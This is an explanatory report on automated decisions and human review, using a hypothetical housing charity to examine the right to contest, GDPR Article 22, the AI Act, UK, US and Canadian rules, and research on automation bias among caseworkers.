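Nevada's plan to use a language model for unemployment benefit claims is closer to Larkgate's work. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the model reads hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. At least one human referee reviews each recommendation. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

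On paper, this is not a solely automated decision, but few people could read a hearing transcript properly in five minutes. A referee who agrees only has to sign, while one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the state then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could reveal faults in the model, but agreeing is much less work, so the ruling would usually be only as good as the model.

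Before relying on a language model to rank applicants, Larkgate could test whether the model gives the same answer to the same case. Staff could take 50 old applications, reword each one without changing the facts, and run both versions. If an applicant's place changes a lot because her letter is less fluent, the ranking partly measures writing skill. The test takes little effort and can rule out a bad ranking, but a consistent ranking could still be wrong.

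### Huq's argument against a right to a human decision

Huq makes the fullest case against giving people a right to a human decision. People already choose the data and goals of every automated system, so Huq takes the right to mean human judgement after the system has classified someone. Huq then considers what could justify such a right.

- **Accuracy.** On tasks that both can do, machines often make fewer errors overall. Nobody has a right to a perfect decision, only to a process that keeps errors acceptably low.
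- **Taking part.** Facing a powerful stranger who sums you up in minutes can be humiliating. An impersonal system may respect a person's dignity more.
- **Giving reasons.** People may know facts that the system lacks, but a reviewer who hears them will also believe some false stories and reverse some correct decisions.
- **Reasoned and individual treatment.** Officials often give no reasons and also rely on generalisations. The designers of a system build their reasons into it in advance.
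- **Effects on society.** Regular audits are a more direct remedy for excessive trust in machines, and an individual right does little to correct an imbalance of power.

Huq takes the point about giving reasons most seriously, and discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person investigated and found the mistake. Huq replies that we should count every error the process makes, not just the error in one case, and that improving the data would help everyone in Taylor's position. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards, instead of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or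 machines make them.

The argument is strong, but Huq limits it to decisions that an organisation makes in large numbers and has enough past data for. Huq also says that machines are not suitable for decisions with an ethical component. Larkgate's ranking has one, because someone has to decide how much a child's schooling counts against an adult's illness. By Huq's reasoning, the charity shouldn't leave the ranking to a system alone, although it could let a system check incomes against a limit.

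Huq's claim that human review "seems generally to increase net error rates" is also too broad. The evidence comes mostly from criminal justice, where officials overrode risk scores that researchers had tested against later offending. In Michigan, findings that also involved an investigator were wrong much less often than findings made by the computer alone. The results probably differ because people tend to make well-tested predictions worse and untested rules better. An organisation therefore needs to know how accurate its system is before it can use Huq's argument, and many don't know.

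### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They model it on due process, the US constitutional principle that the government must follow fair procedures before taking away something important. They want this right in addition to audits and other system-wide controls, so they can accept much of what Huq says about fixing systems and still disagree about individual rights.

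A right to contest lets the system decide quickly, after which the person can object and supply facts and arguments that only they have. Kaminski and Urban place designs for this right on two scales, from precise rules to flexible standards and from procedure alone to rights about the substance of the decision. Larkgate could write a precise rule that a refused applicant has 14 days to send new evidence and gets an answer within five days. Under a flexible standard, it would promise a fair review within a reasonable time. Both of these concern procedure, whereas a substantive right could establish, for example, that a missing landlord's letter is never enough to justify a refusal.

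Michigan shows the main weakness of relying on the right to contest a decision. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud cases, or 7%. Nobody had appealed in the other cases, and the agency later reversed about 44,000 of those findings. These people could have appealed, but the findings against them were reversed only when the state reviewed its own work. Huq expects money and education to influence who appeals, and notices left unread in an online mailbox make the problem worse.

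This is a reason to improve the right rather than abandon it. Larkgate would need to send the decision in a way the applicant will notice, explain it in plain words and hold back any penalty until the time for a challenge has passed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both kinds of protection. For the people affected, it recommended a clear path to review and departmental websites that disclose the use of automated decisions and explain the process in plain language. For the system as a whole, it recommended that independent experts be able to inspect the rules and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The tribunal decisions on Robodebt could have ended the scheme years earlier if someone had been obliged to act on them.

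### If the system is more accurate than the reviewer

Suppose Larkgate's system really does make fewer mistakes than its caseworkers. Having them review every output may then add errors. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the reviewers' detection rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the system gets 5% of 1,200 applications wrong, that is 60 errors. Reviewers who catch half of them fix 30, but they do more harm than good if they also wrongly change more than 2.6% of the 1,140 correct decisions. If the system's error rate is only 1%, that limit falls to 0.5%, so reviewers of a more accurate system have to be more careful about overruling it.

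The argument about missing facts still holds, but more narrowly. The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out that a formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The probation studies suggest that people too often think they have found such an exception. Larkgate could therefore let caseworkers change a result only if they can name a relevant fact that the system didn't have or got wrong.

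The dignity argument for a hearing doesn't depend on accuracy. A correct refusal can still feel like an insult if nobody listened. Huq is right that some people would prefer a machine to an unsympathetic official, but this is a reason to offer a choice. A charity can let applicants talk to a person without giving that person the power to overrule a better system on a hunch.

An organisation can also stay accountable without having someone approve each case, but it needs a named person who decides to use the system, knows its error rate and can switch it off. Requiring approval of every case can even weaken accountability if it lets managers blame a junior caseworker for a fault in the software.

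The argument about repeated errors holds up best, because a system can have a low average error rate and still be wrong about everyone in a particular group. Suppose the system's only errors are the 60 people staying on friends' sofas, while caseworkers would get 120 applications wrong at random. The system makes half as many mistakes, but someone on a friend's sofa is certain to get the wrong answer from it, compared with a 10% risk from a caseworker. If she applied again, the system would be wrong again, while two independent caseworkers would both be wrong only 1% of the time.

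Most of the 60 would be better off with caseworkers, and most other applicants with the system. Larkgate doesn't have to choose between them if it finds the fault, because a single change to the scoring would help all 60. This is an advantage of automation, since correcting a habit across a team of caseworkers is much harder. But to find the fault, someone has to monitor results across groups.

### Approving automatically and reviewing refusals

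A common compromise is to let the system approve applications alone and have a person decide every case it would refuse. Most people get help quickly, and a caseworker listens to those who would otherwise be refused.

Suppose the council pays Larkgate to give a £40 energy voucher to everyone below an income limit. Of 1,000 applicants, the system approves 800 and proposes to refuse 200, including 20 who qualify. At ten minutes each, caseworkers can read the proposed refusals in 33 hours, while reading every application would take 167. If they find 15 of the 20 who qualify and wrongly approve 9 of the other 180, their review adds £360 in undeserved vouchers. Larkgate should accept that cost because 15 more people get the help they were entitled to.

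Huq objects even to this arrangement, first because reviewers will approve some people who don't qualify. They will, but an organisation can reasonably accept several wrong vouchers to prevent one wrong refusal. Huq also argues that a person has nothing useful to add where the law sets a fixed list of relevant facts. Robodebt is a good counterexample, because the relevant fact was clear (what the person had earned in each fortnight) and the system had it wrong. Huq's last and most serious objection is that reviewing single cases can delay a proper repair of the system. Larkgate can meet it by recording why each refusal was overturned and changing the system when the same reason keeps coming up. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose such faults.

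The compromise works much less well for the hardship fund, because applicants who lose out to an automatic approval stay low on the list and are never sent to the caseworker as refusals. For a fund like this, a person has to compare applicants before anyone gets a grant, or at least approve the cut-off and look closely at the cases on both sides of it.

Automatic approval can also harm the person approved. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal all involved authorities trying to recover money they had already paid. If Larkgate's system wrongly approves a £640 grant and the charity asks for it back six months later, the applicant may be worse off than if the system had refused her, because she has already spent the money on rent. A charity that approves automatically should therefore bear the cost of its mistakes, and ask for money back only if a person has reviewed the case and found good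 evidence of deliberate deception.

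## What the law says about automated decisions and human review

European data protection law limits when a system may decide alone. Where it allows this, it gives people something close to the right to contest that Kaminski and Urban defend, but not the general right to a human decision that Huq argues against. Since February 2026, the UK has allowed much more automated decision-making than the EU. For example, suppose Larkgate opens a Dublin office and runs the same hardship fund there with the same scoring system.

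### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision that a system makes alone. This sounds like a right that someone has to claim, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A system may make such a decision alone only if one of these is true:

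- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards. An organisation may use special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

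The Dublin fund would struggle to use any of the exceptions. A hardship grant is usually a gift, not a contract, and no law authorises Larkgate to automate it. Consent has to be free, and a tenant facing eviction can't freely refuse if the scoring system is her only way to get help. Her consent could be free if Larkgate let her choose a caseworker instead, but only if that choice didn't ruin her chances. Having a caseworker make every decision would be simpler, because Article 22 doesn't apply if a person was meaningfully involved.

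Once a caseworker has been involved, Article 22 no longer entitles a refused applicant to a second review, so someone who got a mediocre human review may have fewer rights than someone refused by an automated system alone. Larkgate should let both challenge the result.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. In case C-634/21, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of the method, but treated the weights used in the calculation as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

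The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, and the agency that did have the explanation could have declined to give it.

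If several Irish housing charities set up a central body to score applicants, and each charity nearly always followed the score, then by the same reasoning the central body would be making the decisions and would have to answer to the applicants. The judgment was about contracts, so it is not certain to apply to grants, and the Court did not say how heavily an organisation has to rely on a score. If an ordinary supplier instead calculates scores on Larkgate's instructions, Larkgate is responsible.

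A charity can look for this problem in its own records. If its final decisions differ from the scores in only 1% of cases, it should check whether the caseworkers' notes in the other 99% mention anything besides the score. Without such notes, the charity would struggle to show a regulator that its caseworkers made the decisions instead of just accepting the scores.

### What an organisation has to explain

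The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's finances as too weak.

The Court held that the person must receive a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because few people could follow either. The Court suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which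 then weighs the competing interests.

Larkgate's Dublin office could write:

> Your application scored 41. This month we gave grants to people who scored 55 or more. Your score was below that mainly because we had no date for your eviction. With an eviction date in the next 14 days, you would have scored 63.

This is short, and it tells the applicant which document to send. Larkgate can produce it easily for a weighted score by changing one value and recalculating. It is harder with a language model, because the reasons in its output may not be what produced the answer. Staff would have to rerun the case with the eviction date added and see whether the result changes.

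UK courts may take either judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because both came after the Brexit transition period ended.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. The only larger one, Meta's €1.2 billion fine, was for sending data to the United States, so Uber's is the largest for automated decisions.

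The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted them to the French regulator, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Board dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, while Gore-Langton gives 2020 to 2022.

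The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the systems closed the account permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The authority concluded that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. It also found that the violations had since stopped.

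Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. It told Reuters that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. These statements don't address the findings about earlier years. Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final decision as of October 8, 2026.

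The Dublin office could make the same mistake on a small scale. If software freezes a family's monthly support because it flags their claim as possibly false, the family may miss the rent before anyone investigates. Calling the freeze temporary would probably not help Larkgate, because the Dutch authority counted temporary suspensions too. The software could instead alert a caseworker, who decides whether to stop the next payment.

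### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises the package. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows the two changes the Commission wanted to make to Article 22. The article would state that organisations may make solely automated decisions in the same three situations as before, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

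The change to the contract exception would probably matter more in practice. A landlord who screens tenants automatically currently has to argue that the automation is necessary, which is difficult if staff could read the applications. Under the proposal, the automation could count as necessary even if staff could read them.

The EU's data protection regulators said the changes to Article 22 needed clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. Member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have mostly resisted the change from a right to a permission. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that the Council had dropped the change. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed keeping both the prohibition, with limited exceptions, and the clarification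 about contracts. The next draft, in May (Council of the EU, 2026), again contained the right not to be subject to such decisions and kept human intervention among the minimum safeguards.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl expects this in February 2027. The Parliament doesn't seem eager to weaken the rules either. A joint draft from two of its committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital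 Omnibus draft report* (2026).

Article 22 therefore applies unchanged for now. Even if the clarification about contracts becomes law, it will have little effect on the Dublin hardship fund, because a grant usually isn't a contract. It could matter if Larkgate let flats or used software to reject job applicants.

### What the AI Act adds for high-risk systems

The GDPR's ban depends on whether a person was involved in the decision. The AI Act's duties depend on the use of the system, and they apply even if a person makes the final decision. They cover uses that the Act lists as high-risk, two of which are especially relevant here:

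- **Benefits.** Public authorities, or others acting for them, use a system to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim these.
- **Emergencies.** A system assesses and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, or triages patients in emergency healthcare.

The list also includes systems for recruitment, admission to education and credit scoring.

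Larkgate's Dublin hardship fund would not fall under the entry on benefits, since the charity gives out its own money. But if the city council paid Larkgate to distribute energy vouchers and a system checked who qualified, the charity would probably be acting for a public authority. A crisis chatbot would be an emergency triage system if it decided which callers to put through to an ambulance first, but not just because its users are distressed.

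A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting scanned documents by type. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to evaluate someone's circumstances or behaviour. An urgency score for benefit claimants would therefore stay high-risk even if an official called it preparatory.

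Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so an organisation could comply with Article 14 and still break the GDPR's ban.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them.

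Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of one of these systems and they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly set out the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a caseworker signed the decision, which fills part of the gap left by Article 22.

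The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on this list. The Council approved the Omnibus on June 29, 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it entered into force on July 27 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). Article 86 is in a different chapter but relies on the same classification of systems, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027 either. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

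### The UK's change from a ban to permission

Until early 2026, the UK had its own copy of Article 22, with the same ban and exceptions. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, titled *Automated decision-making*, replaced it with four new articles, which have been in force since February 5, 2026. They form a section of the UK GDPR called *Automated individual decision-making*:

- **Article 22A** defines a significant decision and a solely automated one.
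- **Article 22B** restricts solely automated decisions that use special category data or rely on one particular legal basis.
- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for all other solely automated significant decisions, and for those that Article 22B allows.
- **Article 22D** lets the government specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect, and add safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, which can't amend Article 22C.

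Under Article 22C, an organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. An organisation that does this can rely on most of the legal bases for using personal data when it lets a system decide alone. These include legitimate interests, where the organisation has a good reason that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Larkgate may therefore automate a decision in the UK unless a restriction applies, whereas in Dublin it would have to find an exception to a ban.

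The new rules could save a lot of time. Suppose the UK system decides all 1,200 applications and refuses 900. Appeals resolved 7% of Michigan's fraud cases. If the same share of refused applicants challenge the result, caseworkers will have 63 cases to review. At half an hour each, that takes about 32 hours a month, compared with 200 hours to read every application. But as in Michigan, wrong refusals would stand if nobody challenged them.

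### How to tell whether the UK rules apply

Larkgate needs the Article 22C safeguards only for decisions that are significant and solely automated. The law doesn't define "decision". ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes it as a conclusion or outcome that someone or something reaches after consideration or analysis, and that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. The system has to evaluate personal information, not just apply a simple rule that a person has already set.

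The ICO gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept. Software that rejects the other cards is only carrying out the business's decision. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a decision if it analyses someone's rental history, ratings and payment behaviour to judge whether they may rent an expensive property.

At Larkgate, software that closes the form at the published deadline applies a simple rule, while the urgency score is a decision. An income limit is harder to classify. It is probably a simple rule if the software only compares the income the applicant enters with £20,000. If the software estimates her income from bank statements, it evaluates her personal information. Even with a simple rule, a charity should check the data the rule depends on, as Robodebt's income averaging showed.

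Granting or refusing a public benefit has a legal effect and is therefore *significant*. For decisions without a legal effect, the ICO tells organisations to consider how much they affect people's finances, health and housing, among other things. Refusing a hardship grant qualifies because it can lead to eviction. A £40 voucher may matter little to one person but be another's only way to heat their flat. If an organisation can't confidently tell which people would be seriously affected, it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

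A favourable decision can also be significant. The new UK rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies mention only "adverse" effects, but Article 22A omits that word. If Larkgate's system approves vouchers without a caseworker, the charity should therefore provide the safeguards to people it approves as well as to those it refuses. This could matter to someone who received less than she asked for.

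A decision is *solely automated* unless a person was meaningfully involved. Typing in the data or designing the system doesn't count. Article 22A also requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A caseworker can easily check a missing date, but may be unable to question a score built from 40 pieces of information about someone's behaviour.

The rules for the intelligence services in the same Act support a strict reading. Under those rules, the restrictions do not apply if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Parliament could have applied this weaker test to everyone, but it required meaningful involvement for charities and public bodies. An unused "reject" button on a caseworker's screen is therefore unlikely to count as meaningful involvement.

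### Why health and ethnicity data change the answer

The looser UK rules are much less useful to charities than to a shop that sells on credit, because charities often need special category data. A housing charity asks about illness and disability, a refugee charity asks about ethnic origin and religion, and even the client list of an HIV charity reveals something about the clients' health.

If a significant decision uses such data even partly, Article 22B prohibits a system from making it alone, unless one of these conditions applies:

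- The decision is based entirely on personal data that the person has explicitly agreed to the organisation using.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and there is also a reason of substantial public interest that the law recognises.
- The law requires or authorises the decision, and there is also such a reason.

Suppose Larkgate's form asks about serious illness because it makes eviction more dangerous, and the system adds points for it. The charity could ask applicants for explicit consent, but it has to cover all the personal data behind the decision. If the score also uses a payment record that the landlord sent without the tenant's agreement, the consent condition isn't met. As in Dublin, consent also has to be freely given. The other conditions rarely help, because the grant isn't a contract and no law requires or authorises Larkgate to give it. In practice,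 a caseworker has to make the decision.

Larkgate could stop asking about illness, but then the system would rank a tenant on dialysis no higher than a healthy one with the same arrears. The stricter rule might still apply, because applicants mention cancer, depression or a disabled child in their letters, and a language model that reads the letters processes that information whether or not anyone told it to add points. A charity that gives a model free text to rank should assume the stricter rule applies.

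The other restriction in Article 22B concerns a legal basis called recognised legitimate interest, which covers certain pre-approved purposes in the public interest. These include safeguarding vulnerable people, so a charity may well rely on this basis for referrals about adults at risk. If it does, it must not let a system make significant decisions about those referrals on its own. The charity could rely on ordinary legitimate interests instead, but it would then have to weigh its reasons against the effect on the people concerned. There seems to be little reason for a charity to avoid human review in safeguarding cases.

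### When an official signs an AI recommendation

UK public bodies must also follow public law, whether or not a decision involved an automated system. *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1977) established the principle that a decision-maker has to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In that case, a newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to reorganise local schools, and the courts ruled against the Education Secretary, who had ordered the council to go ahead.

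*AI in local decision making*, by Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises councils, applies this duty to AI. It warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the source, relevance or quality of the key inputs.

Suppose a system recommends that a council refuse someone emergency housing because she "has accommodation available", and an officer signs the refusal. Her file mentions that the accommodation is a friend's sofa until Friday. The officer had the authority to disagree but didn't ask the obvious question of where she would stay after that, so a court could find the inquiry inadequate. In homelessness cases, the Housing Act 1996 also requires the council to make the necessary inquiries.

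The duty to inquire has limits. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority would have thought the inquiry sufficient, not just because the officer could have asked more questions. An officer should know what data the system used, how old the data were, what the system couldn't take into account and whether it has known weaknesses in cases like this one, but doesn't have to understand every calculation.

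In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of facial recognition breached its equality duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer's wish to keep details confidential did not remove the duty. Before a council buys a system, it should therefore make sure the contract gives it the right to test the system for bias.

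Larkgate doesn't normally have these public-law duties when it spends its own money. If a council pays it to decide who gets a public service, the council remains responsible, and a court might also treat Larkgate as exercising a public function.

### Colorado, California and Canada

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI (SB 24-205). It covers systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, decisions about areas such as housing, employment, education, healthcare and essential government services. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation must give reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and allow an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The law has no general exemption for nonprofits that do business in the state, though organisations with fewer than 50 employees can avoid some of the paperwork.

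The legislature postponed the start of this law from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, it reportedly replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The replacement reportedly keeps human review after an unfavourable decision, but a nonprofit with applicants in Colorado should confirm which law applies before it designs a process.

California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decisions about housing, employment, education, healthcare and financial services. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. A business must notify people in advance and let them opt out, though it can often replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has the power to overturn the decision. The rules cover for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so most nonprofits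 are exempt. However, the rules do cover a nonprofit that controls such a business or is controlled by it, shares its branding and receives personal data from it.

California's employment discrimination rules apply to most employers with at least five employees, including nonprofits that aren't religious. Since October 2025, the rules have expressly covered automated systems. The rules don't require a person to approve each decision, but an employer can be liable if its software discriminates.

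Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments, so a charity would normally encounter it only as a contractor. Unlike Article 22, it covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. A department assesses each system's likely impact and assigns it one of four levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The department must also explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

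Quebec's private-sector privacy law is more relevant to charities. It covers organised economic activity even if it isn't commercial, so it applies to many nonprofits. An organisation that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell that person. On request, it must also explain the main reasons and let them put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision.

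### The rules compared

| Law | What triggers the duty | When a person reviews the case | Whom it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated significant decision | Before it takes effect, unless an exception applies, and then usually afterwards on request | Public bodies, companies and charities |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2, 2027 | Use of a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | No general review of each case, but overseers must be able to intervene | Providers and users of the system, including charities |
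| UK: Articles 22A to 22D, ordinary data | A solely automated significant decision | Afterwards, on request | Public bodies, companies and charities |
| UK: Article 22B, special category data | A significant decision that uses such data, even partly | Before, unless a condition applies | Public bodies, companies and charities |
| UK: duty to inquire (*Tameside*) | A decision by a public body, with or without AI | Before | Public bodies and others exercising public functions |
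| Colorado: 2024 law, reportedly replaced | AI is a substantial factor in a listed type of decision | Afterwards, on appeal | Organisations doing business in the state, including nonprofits |
| California: privacy rules, from January 1, 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a listed type of decision | Afterwards, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds, and few nonprofits |
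| Canada: federal directive | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | Before, at the two higher impact levels | Federal departments |
| Quebec: private-sector law | A decision made entirely by automated means | Afterwards, on request | Private organisations, including many nonprofits |

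## How people fail to catch a system's errors

UK and EU law, like some AI developers' terms, often relies on a person to review an output before it takes effect. That person may have the authority to change a decision, and may have enough time to read the file and intend to read it, but still approve a wrong answer. Suppose a Larkgate caseworker has 48 scored applications to sign off in an eight-hour day, at ten minutes each. Several things could make the caseworker miss an error, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

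### Trusting the score over the file

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, omission errors and commission errors (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a caseworker sees a low urgency score, skims the application and misses the letter about Thursday's court hearing. In a commission error, someone acts on the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker rejects a woman's application because the screen shows "income above limit", although the payslips in her file stop in March, when she lost her job.

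*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a charity's work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles and gave each of them 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a US programme that helps poor households buy food. They randomly chose 94 of them to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test, so they controlled how many were wrong.

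Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with one scored 21 percentage points higher on average. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where caseworkers were right 75% of the time without a chatbot and only about 30% of the time with a wrong suggestion. Years in the job were only weakly related to accuracy.

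Specialists seem to do better, but the figures are hard to compare. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the percentage understates how often wrong advice persuaded them.

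People may defer to advice from any source, not just machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's prediction more closely than an equivalent one from a human expert. If Larkgate's caseworkers defer to people as readily as to software, a second reviewer who can see the first one's decision may just agree with it.

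### Accepting advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer can also check some people's files less carefully than others'. The caseworker might question a low score for a mother of two but accept the same score for a single man with a criminal record because it seems about right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

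The civil servants in the third experiment did not do this. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but only one of the two experiments that tested for the effect found it.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of real court decisions in which a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted whether the judge would depart from the algorithm's sentencing advice. Some of those departures may have had good reasons. At Larkgate, each override could look sensible on its own, and a manager would see a bias only by comparing overrides across groups of applicants.

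### Time, tiredness and effort

A caseworker who is tired or facing a backlog may read only the score and the first paragraph. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that earlier research links time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on automated advice. Newer results are less clear. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

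The food stamp test is weak evidence about the effects of tiredness. Caseworkers answered faster as the test went on, but those with a chatbot became slightly more accurate while those without one became slightly less so. Tired people may accept more of a chatbot's answers, which would help on average if the chatbot is usually right and hide the harm on questions where it is wrong. A test of 45 questions is also much less tiring than a week of distressing housing cases.

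People may also catch fewer errors when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that the figures came from an AI, but had chosen the figures and inserted errors themselves. Participants who had to type in the right value for any figure they marked wrong caught fewer of the errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower.

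Larkgate's case software could easily create the same incentive. If approving a score takes one click and changing it takes a written justification, a caseworker with 20 files left will be tempted to approve. Requiring a justification may still be worthwhile because it discourages changes made on a hunch, but the charity should expect it to prevent some correct changes too.

### Fear of blame and loss of skill

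A caseworker who approves a wrong score can blame the software, but one who overrides a score takes the blame alone if the decision turns out badly. Suppose a caseworker overrides a score to move an applicant up the list, and the applicant turns out to have made up her eviction notice. If the manager asks only about overrides that went wrong, the staff will soon stop overriding scores.

Clerks in Polish job centres seem to have let a system's errors stand. From 2014, a computer-generated profile placed unemployed people in one of three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Critics attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. The low figure alone doesn't show which reason mattered most, or how many profiles were wrong. Poland scrapped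 the system in 2019.

I found no experiment that isolates the effect of fear of blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system carry "no career cost" where managers measure how many cases staff complete. This advice is sensible, but it is a design principle rather than an experimental finding.
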